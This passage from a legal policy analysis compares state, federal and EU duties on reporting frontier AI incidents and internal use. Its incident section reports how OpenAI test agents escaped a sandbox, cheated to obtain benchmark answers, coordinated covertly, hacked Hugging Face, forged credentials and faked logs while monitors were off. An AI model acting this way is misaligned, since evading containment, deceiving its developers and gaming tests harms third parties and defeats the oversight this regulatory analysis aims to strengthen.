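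A developer can also use one internal-use summary for all three states, at least for now, because the statutes ask for the same thing in the same words. It still has to file the summary in each state. The New York and Illinois laws add their duties to those under other laws, and neither accepts a filing in another state as a substitute. Only equivalent federal rules can take the place of the state duties, and in New York they can do so only for incident reports, so the internal-use summary would still be due there.

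Sending the same document to all three states has two drawbacks for the developer. First, if DIGIT issues a template, the developer must either send the fuller New York version everywhere or maintain two versions. Second, a sensitive passage is only as safe as the least careful of the three offices, so a cautious lawyer has reason to write every summary for the state with the loosest confidentiality rules.

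*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help the agencies compare reports, but developers would still have to file in each state unless the legislatures changed the law.

### Convergence and its critics

Supporters see the similarity as the main achievement. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws form a coherent regime, and that many companies will meet the strictest common standard everywhere, as global firms did with Europe's data protection rules. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute,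 is also supportive, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker presented his state's law as part of a national framework built by states because Congress had not acted.

Dunne's argument works better for public documents than for confidential ones. Once a company publishes an Illinois audit, Californians can read it too. A fuller summary written under New York's rules would stay in New York unless the company or DIGIT shared it elsewhere. Copying California's law has also spread its weaknesses, such as the lack of any express duty on the agency to read what it receives.

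The industry objects that states should not govern a national market. Thierer warned Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* of a confusing and costly patchwork of state laws, with California and New York dictating policy for the whole country. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a constitutional case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. They argue that many state AI bills, including proposals then pending in California and New York, impose costs far beyond state borders that outweigh the local benefits.

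The complaint about cost dates from September 2025, before New York adopted California's text and before Illinois acted. It is now weak for internal-use summaries, because sending the same document to two more agencies costs a company with over $500 million in revenue very little. The parts that differ between states will cost more: the audit, the registration fees and any future New York rules.

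The question about local benefit is harder to dismiss. A model that escaped its developer's control could hurt people in Chicago as easily as in San Francisco, so Illinois has an interest in the risk. But a third copy of a summary makes Illinois safer only if someone there reads it and can act on it. New York covers only models with some connection to the state, which partly answers the objection that it is regulating the whole country. Illinois put no such limit on its summaries, so the objection is stronger there.

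## Reporting incidents that happen inside the developer

All three states also require developers to report certain events soon after they occur. An incident report can cover a danger that a quarterly summary will miss because nobody at the company had thought to assess it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. California officials said the event fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

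### Four kinds of incident, two deadlines

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in section 22757.11(d):

- **Weight theft:** unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
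- **Deception:** a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

New York and Illinois use the same definition (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so any gap in it will exist in those states too.

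Under section 22757.13(c), every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million, must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions. If a developer loses control of a model that could kill someone tomorrow but has not yet harmed anyone, the rule does not require a warning unless the model also deceived the developer.

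The report must state whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". Because the Act does not define internal use, a developer could reasonably answer either way about a model that misbehaved during a test. The answer doesn't affect whether the developer must report the incident, but it may affect who can read the report, since the strict need-to-know rule covers reports related to internal use.

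Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a company hacked by an AI model could file a report itself, though Cal OES would not have to review it.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI models took part in the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use. The other model did most of the damage. It was a research model of similar size that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release.

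OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent (a model with tools that let it act on its own) has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such activity so that it could see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

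Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Instead of giving up, agents exploited weaknesses in an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service to reach the internet and to post messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

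The agents then looked for the answers on Hugging Face. They got in by combining login credentials that users had left exposed online with previously unknown flaws in the platform. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

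The attack did not affect the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating and expected the grading program to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI's published accounts give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
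| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff linked the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff took it offline and blocked known weaknesses; OpenAI resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems |
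| July 16–17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests; the two companies matched stolen credentials and connected the events |
| July 21 | | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |
| July 28 | | OpenAI said agents had also used accounts on four other services |
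| August 26 | | OpenAI published its full technical report |

Hugging Face detected the break-in first and disclosed it publicly three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But about seven weeks before that alert, OpenAI employees had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

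OpenAI (2026) also had to correct its first statement. It initially called the model "pre-release", which suggested a future product, and a week later described it as a research prototype that it had never planned to release.

OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that many of its internal models write out as they work, but it was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. Even so, a reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident depends heavily on whether the company is monitoring its models.

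### Applying the four definitions

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was almost certainly right for three of the four kinds of incident.

The **weight theft** ground does not apply because nobody was hurt. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most capable model to a public website, the law would not have required a report on this ground without a death or bodily injury. The Act's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition that includes theft causing only property damage, but that definition determines which employees are protected, not what developers must report.

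The breach does not qualify as **catastrophic harm** because it did too little damage. It involved two kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But the definition also sets a minimum scale of harm, and the natural reading is that a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when harm on that scale occurs. The stolen code and data would count toward the total because property includes intangible property, but nothing suggests they were worth close to the $1 billion threshold. The Act also excludes any fall in a company's share price.

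**Loss of control** fits the breach well in the ordinary sense, but the law again requires death or bodily injury. If an escaped model destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody, the developer would not have to report it on this ground or as catastrophic harm.

**Deception** is the only one of the four that does not require anyone to have been harmed, and the state's reading of it is open to challenge. The behavior has to meet three conditions.

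The first is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence suggests that some did. According to Mission Local, METR's independent investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI reported that agents forged administrator credentials. A company could argue that forging a credential is ordinary hacking rather than deception, but it would be hard to argue the same about faking a log.

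The second condition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's own controls. The test OpenAI was running, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking of assigned software inside a sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena likewise think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, since nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

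Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition, that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a mass-casualty event, and this is the best argument for the state's position. But the clause concerns increased risk, and an incident that does little harm can still reveal a serious risk. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot", locked away the model's weights and stopped all work on it. A company that reacted this way would struggle to argue that it had learned nothing material about the danger.

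So by late August there was a reasonable case that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach as deception. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies, which is true but does not settle whether it covered this one.

### What a mandatory report would have added

If the duty had applied from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21. The report could have been very short, since the Act requires little detail. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

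An earlier report might have mattered more. If the June takeover of the package service had been reportable, and the reporting period had begun with the alert on June 27, California's deadline would have fallen on July 12, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois adopted would have fallen on June 30, 11 days before the break-in. A state agency might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI's on-call staff did, but it might at least have asked why the test was still running.

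The deception clause makes such early reports unlikely, because a developer must judge whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it has anything to report. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is supposed to produce this information. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if no one has been harmed. Where a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. This is a better design for events inside a developer, where the facts may take weeks to establish.

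### What other developers disclosed

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had a model escape. In April 2026 it disclosed that an early version of Mythos had got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher about it, according to Fortune (2026). Testers had told the model to try to escape, so the exclusion for evaluations fits this incident much better than it fits the Hugging Face breach.

Other companies' models hacked real organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes these cases:

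- **Anthropic** said its models had hacked three other organizations during testing.
- **Meta** said one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access.
- **Google** confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. Google disclosed its hacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

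These disclosures show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, and that a developer's silence is weak evidence of safety. In July, two months after Google's three hacks, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that the lack of reports from Google, Meta and others did not mean nothing had happened.

But the disclosures cannot show how often models escape. Companies have not published how many comparable tests they ran, and they have no shared definition of an incident. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more cases than one that does not, and will look worse if it publishes them. The cases are also not fully independent. Irregular, a security startup, ran the tests involved in both the Meta and Google hacks, and attributed Meta's to a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Counting each hacked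 organization as a separate failure could therefore overstate the number of failures, though the count also leaves out undisclosed cases.

There may be many undisclosed cases. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

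Companies also decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the models' behavior, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, according to Mission Local. The researchers agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore report a good deal about the agents but very little about why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests.

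### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also "compromise the third party's confidential information" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

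This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach. It does not require injury, deception or a billion dollars in damage, and the word "could" allows it to apply before anyone suffers a loss. But it is limited to third parties, so it would miss agents that seized control of OpenAI's own research systems and went no further. It might also miss the June breach of an Australian Medicare portal, which held only aggregate statistics.

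Extending the law to models in training would fix only part of the problem. SB 53's incident duty already applies to unreleased models, but not to those below the threshold of 10^26 operations, as a model partway through training may be. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the duty because of how the law defines an incident. Monitoring would help a developer discover more events, but the state would learn of them only if the Legislature also changed what developers must report. California published its own recommendations for strengthening the law in November.

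Critics worry that the proposal would protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, says the extra staff, technology and review committees would burden smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat". OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". It has also said its new safeguards came at great cost and delayed its research.

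The objection has force against mandatory monitoring, because the incident duty covers frontier developers of every size and a monitoring rule attached to it would too. The Legislature could avoid most of the problem by limiting the rule to large frontier developers, as it did with internal-use summaries. Kimura himself acknowledged that the protections might be necessary even if they also favored OpenAI. The objection is much weaker against a broader duty to report, because a company that has discovered its model inside someone else's servers can describe the incident in a few paragraphs.

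## Federal reporting in the United States: the Defense Production Act and what followed

The federal government required companies to report on frontier models before any state did, and companies had to report while they were still planning to train a model. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that imposed this requirement. Federal officials have since relied on voluntary promises from companies.

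### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks included evading human control through deception, so loss of control was a federal concern two years before SB 53.

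Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, hacking, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require anyone to run these tests, so a company that never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about it. California's duty to summarize "any assessment" has the same weakness.

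The duty applied above certain computing thresholds, which Commerce could revise. It proposed modest changes in 2024:

| Trigger | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | In one data center, with networking above 100 gigabits per second and capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Networking above 300 gigabits per second and capacity above 10^20 operations per second, with no single-site condition |

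A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Owners had to report where their clusters were and how much computing power each had. This gave the government a rough check on the training reports, since it could question a company that had a very large cluster but reported no training.

### Why a training trigger reaches unreleased models

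A duty that starts with training does not depend on what the company later does with the model. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model in January, starts using it internally in March and releases it in October. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer would have listed the training run in its notice of the previous October 15, if it had planned the run by then. California's first summary would arrive five and a half months later, on March 31. The developer's federal duties would not change if it canceled the release.

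The proposal covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a company could not avoid giving notice by deciding that its model was harmless. California's deception clause, by contrast, depends on the developer's own judgment of the risk.

The proposal counted operations per training run, while California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original training. Under the proposal, a developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for a separate round of reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run reached 10^26. Under SB 53, the two add up to 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is covered.

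The larger limitation is that the proposal tied notices to training, so companies did not have to give notice when employees started using a model internally or when the company gave it new tools and permissions. Commerce could have requested this information, but only if it thought to ask.

### Notices, questions and deadlines

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys industries that matter to national defense, published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The process had five steps:

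1. Each quarter, the company emails BIS a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months. Notices are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October.
2. BIS replies with questions about training, weights, red-team results and anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security. The company has 30 days to answer.
3. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it, and BIS can send it back again.
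4. BIS can ask for clarification, which the company must give within seven days unless BIS grants an extension.
5. A company with nothing new to report must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop.

California has no counterpart to most of this. BIS could have required companies to answer its questions, which Cal OES cannot do. Companies would also have had to confirm when they had nothing to report, so officials could have distinguished a quarter with no reportable activity from a missed filing. SB 53 does not let officials make that distinction.

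BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a combined total of about 5,000 hours a year answering, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. The proposal set no minimum revenue and defined a company broadly enough to include universities.

### Confidentiality, with an exception

BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, codified in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The clause bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information that the President considers confidential, or for which the company requests confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense".

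An official who willfully leaks a report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that willfully fails to report faces the same maximum penalties, and separate laws punish lying to federal officials. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, though the prospect of prison might deter its executives. SB 53, by contrast, sets penalties of up to $1 million for large developers but adds no penalty for state employees who leak reports.

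The exception is useful because it accounts for the harm that secrecy could do. SB 53 has no similar exception for internal-use summaries. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, so a president could probably have used the exception to warn the public about a model likely to attack power stations. It would have been harder to use against a company that had only exaggerated its safety work.

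The clause does not specify whether passing a report to another federal agency counts as disclosure. From 1953 to 1992, a paragraph in the same section expressly barred such sharing, but only for information that the Korean War price-control office had collected. Congress's use of an express ban there suggests that the general clause leaves agencies some room to share.

### Whether the Act allowed it

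Critics questioned whether a defense law could support the scheme, arguing that a president cannot turn a power over military supply into a general power to supervise software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out in a paper that the order arose from concerns about broad societal harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while section 4.2 drew its authority from a Cold War statute meant to ensure the nation's defense.

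The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information to administer it, and since 2003 that power has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cyberdefense tools increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know which models exist, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS also wanted to prepare defense companies for adversaries who might use such models to build weapons.

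These arguments are strong for a model that the military might buy but weaker for one that never leaves the developer, because no defense contractor can build it into anything. Still, an adversary could steal that model, and a study of an industry's capabilities would be incomplete without its best work.

A second objection is that quarterly reports with no end date look like regulation, since a study normally ends. BIS called the scheme an "ongoing assessment", but it had better support in the part of the statute that separately allows the President to require reports and record-keeping "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A challenger might also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance. The scheme would have been an odd case for that doctrine, because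 it required a few thousand hours of paperwork and gave BIS no power to stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the reporting duty was lawful. It probably was, because Congress gave the President very broad power to obtain information under the Defense Production Act. A rule that used the Act to forbid internal use would have been far more vulnerable to legal challenge.

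A revived scheme would face one new difficulty. The Act requires officials to make sure that no "adequate and authoritative data" are already available from a federal "or other responsible agency". Officials could easily meet this requirement in 2024, but a developer could now argue that Cal OES already has its summaries. The government would have a good reply, since a summary of unspecified length hardly counts as adequate.

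### What remained after the revocation

Before proposing the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The proposal refers to information from this survey. The answers do not appear to be public, even in summary form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned anything it could not have read in the companies' own publications.

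President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, when the rule was still a proposal. There seems to be no public record of Commerce finalizing or formally withdrawing the rule.

The power to collect the information comes from the Act, so it survived the order, but the Act itself could lapse. Congress had extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the Senate's draft of a stopgap funding law, would move the date to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the funding law took effect in early September. If the final version kept that provision, the Act expires on December 11 unless Congress acts again. The Act has lapsed before, in October and November 2025, according to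 the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Even then, section 705 allows the President to demand information for two years after the Act ends. A reluctant company could cite a note in the Code that refers to the Act's general expiry clause, but the two-year extension would be pointless if the power expired with the rest of the Act. A president could therefore probably restart the survey by executive order until late 2028. However, a new study of industry's capacity to support the Act's programs would be harder to justify once those programs had ended.

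A pending bill would remove most of this uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and put more emphasis on public health in the definition of national defense. That emphasis could help justify questions about biological weapons. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

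### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

The current administration has chosen not to compel reports. It has instead made four requests of developers, and the public terms of each treat internal models differently:

| Arrangement | What companies would do | Models used only internally | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework (June order, finalized in August) | Give the government access before release | Outside the order's review window; the framework is unpublished | No |
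| Joint Commitment (September) | Monitor and control their models; accept outside evaluation and board review | Probably covered, but with no known duty to report to the government | No |
| Call for incident reports (October) | Notify the government promptly | Apparently covered | No published rule |
| Deadlines for the Joint Commitment (December) | Hire auditors and set internal standards | Probably covered | No |

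Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, and the final order expressly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it qualifies for this review.

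The review period comes before a release, so a company that plans no release has no obvious point at which to offer its model. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably have escaped review, since OpenAI never intended to release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of other gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days proves too short. It also notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

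The framework might say more about internal models, but the public cannot check. On August 3, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how results would be reported. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the White House had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

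This is more secretive than California's system, where the public can read the law that requires the summaries and argue about its flaws, though not read the summaries themselves. Hiding a testing program's rules is much harder to justify than hiding a model's test results, even if some benchmarks must stay classified.

Companies may also feel pressure to cooperate even when cooperation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may be less willing to refuse.

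At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes controls to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment", staff with the authority to stop models from hacking, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review progress. These controls make sense from the day employees start using a model, so the commitment suits internal use better than the testing framework does. However, the progress reports go to the company's own board. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

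**Incident reports.** In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so officials evidently expect reports on models still being tested.

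That list of events is much broader than California's, and the Hugging Face breach would clearly be on it. But the task force has not published a reporting deadline in days or a penalty for failing to report, and it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has 120 days from October 15, until mid-February 2027, and has commissioned a study of risks that includes "model control and accountability". That work could lead to firmer rules.

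The six companies have since agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges also set no date for sending the auditors' findings to the government or publishing them. The auditors could still be at work a year before Illinois requires any, which would be useful if the companies let them examine internal models.

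State law gives these promises a little force. A company that falsely claimed to have met a deadline could be liable under the ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53, though simply missing the deadline would not break any law.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Voluntary pledges matter more if states lose the power to regulate AI. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was signed on December 11, 2025. It argues that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" and directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

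An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That generally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and the morally binding pledge is none of these. Duball reports that Congress has tried before to override state AI rules but is now at an impasse, and that President Trump still opposes federal legislation. The administration's December 2025 order, however, called for working with Congress on a national standard.

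The House draft from June pairs a three-year bar on state laws with a federal disclosure duty. If that duty covered only released models, Congress would be ending the internal-use summaries that states require without replacing them.

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defense agency's contract forbade a developer to disclose anything about a particular model, the developer could argue that it no longer had to mention that model to Cal OES. Such contracts may become more common, because a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

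### Satisfying California through a federal rule

California also offers developers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. Under section 22757.13(h), Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard, California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident reporting duty for as long as the developer follows that standard. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting these requirements.

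Guidance is usually not binding, but a developer that opts into it and then fails to follow it violates California law. If the Super Intelligence Force published its reporting system as guidance, with clear definitions and a deadline, California could make it enforceable against any developer that chose it. Cal OES could not sensibly do this with the August testing framework, because the framework is unpublished and the agency could not show the public that it was equivalent to California's requirements. The old Defense Production Act proposal would not have qualified either, since it had no deadline for reporting incidents.

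A designated federal standard need not require any report to California, so Cal OES might never learn of an incident at a company in the state, and its annual report would leave the incident out. The state should therefore insist on receiving copies of federal reports before it designates any standard, although the Act does not require it to.

None of this would affect reports on internal use. The federal alternative covers only section 22757.13, and the duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12. A developer that reported every incident to the federal government would therefore still have to send Cal OES its quarterly summary.

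## European Union duties for general-purpose models used internally

The European Union gives its regulator far more power than California does to verify what a developer reports, but its AI Act does not clearly state that it covers a model kept inside the company. A developer that never intends to sell a model must therefore first work out whether it has any duties under the Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

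### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, while a system is what people use, which combines one or more models with an interface, tools and hardware. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers companies "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the Union. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market, and the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

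- **Placing on the market** means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. The company must supply it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, though it need not charge for it.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or for the company's own use in the Union.

A company that lets its own engineers use a model has not put it on the market in any ordinary sense. The rule for systems includes "own use", and its omission from the rule for models looks deliberate. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, also ties the model duties to the moment a model is placed on the market.

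The first of Pistillo's two answers is to read "placing on the market" broadly, so that it includes supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. An EU law on deforestation defines commercial activity in roughly that way. But this reading leaves almost no difference between the two terms, and Pistillo accepts that it strains their natural meaning.

The second answer is better. Recital 97 also provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Employees usually use a model through a system, such as a coding agent or a research assistant, and the definition of putting into service expressly includes own use in the Union. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialized models but not those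 built on the most capable ones.

However, the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo gives this exemption little attention, but most cases probably depend on it. The Act does not define "essential". A model that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model looks essential to that product, although the company could reply that its engineers would manage without it, only more slowly.

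The Commission's 2025 guidelines support covering internal use, because they list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Read with recital 97, that example can only mean processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

The question of whether EU duties cover models used only internally became urgent with the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Andrš considers this especially important for AI that designs its own successors, since companies would do much of that work internally.

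### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. AI companies describe much of their internal work as research, so a broad reading would exempt much of it.

Pistillo reads the exclusion narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that it covers only models built for science and used for nothing else, and recital 25 keeps other systems under the Act even if people use them for research. To separate science from product development, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which counts work as scientific research only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, in order to study the misbehavior, would count as scientific research,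 while a model that helps a company use its chips more efficiently would count as product development.

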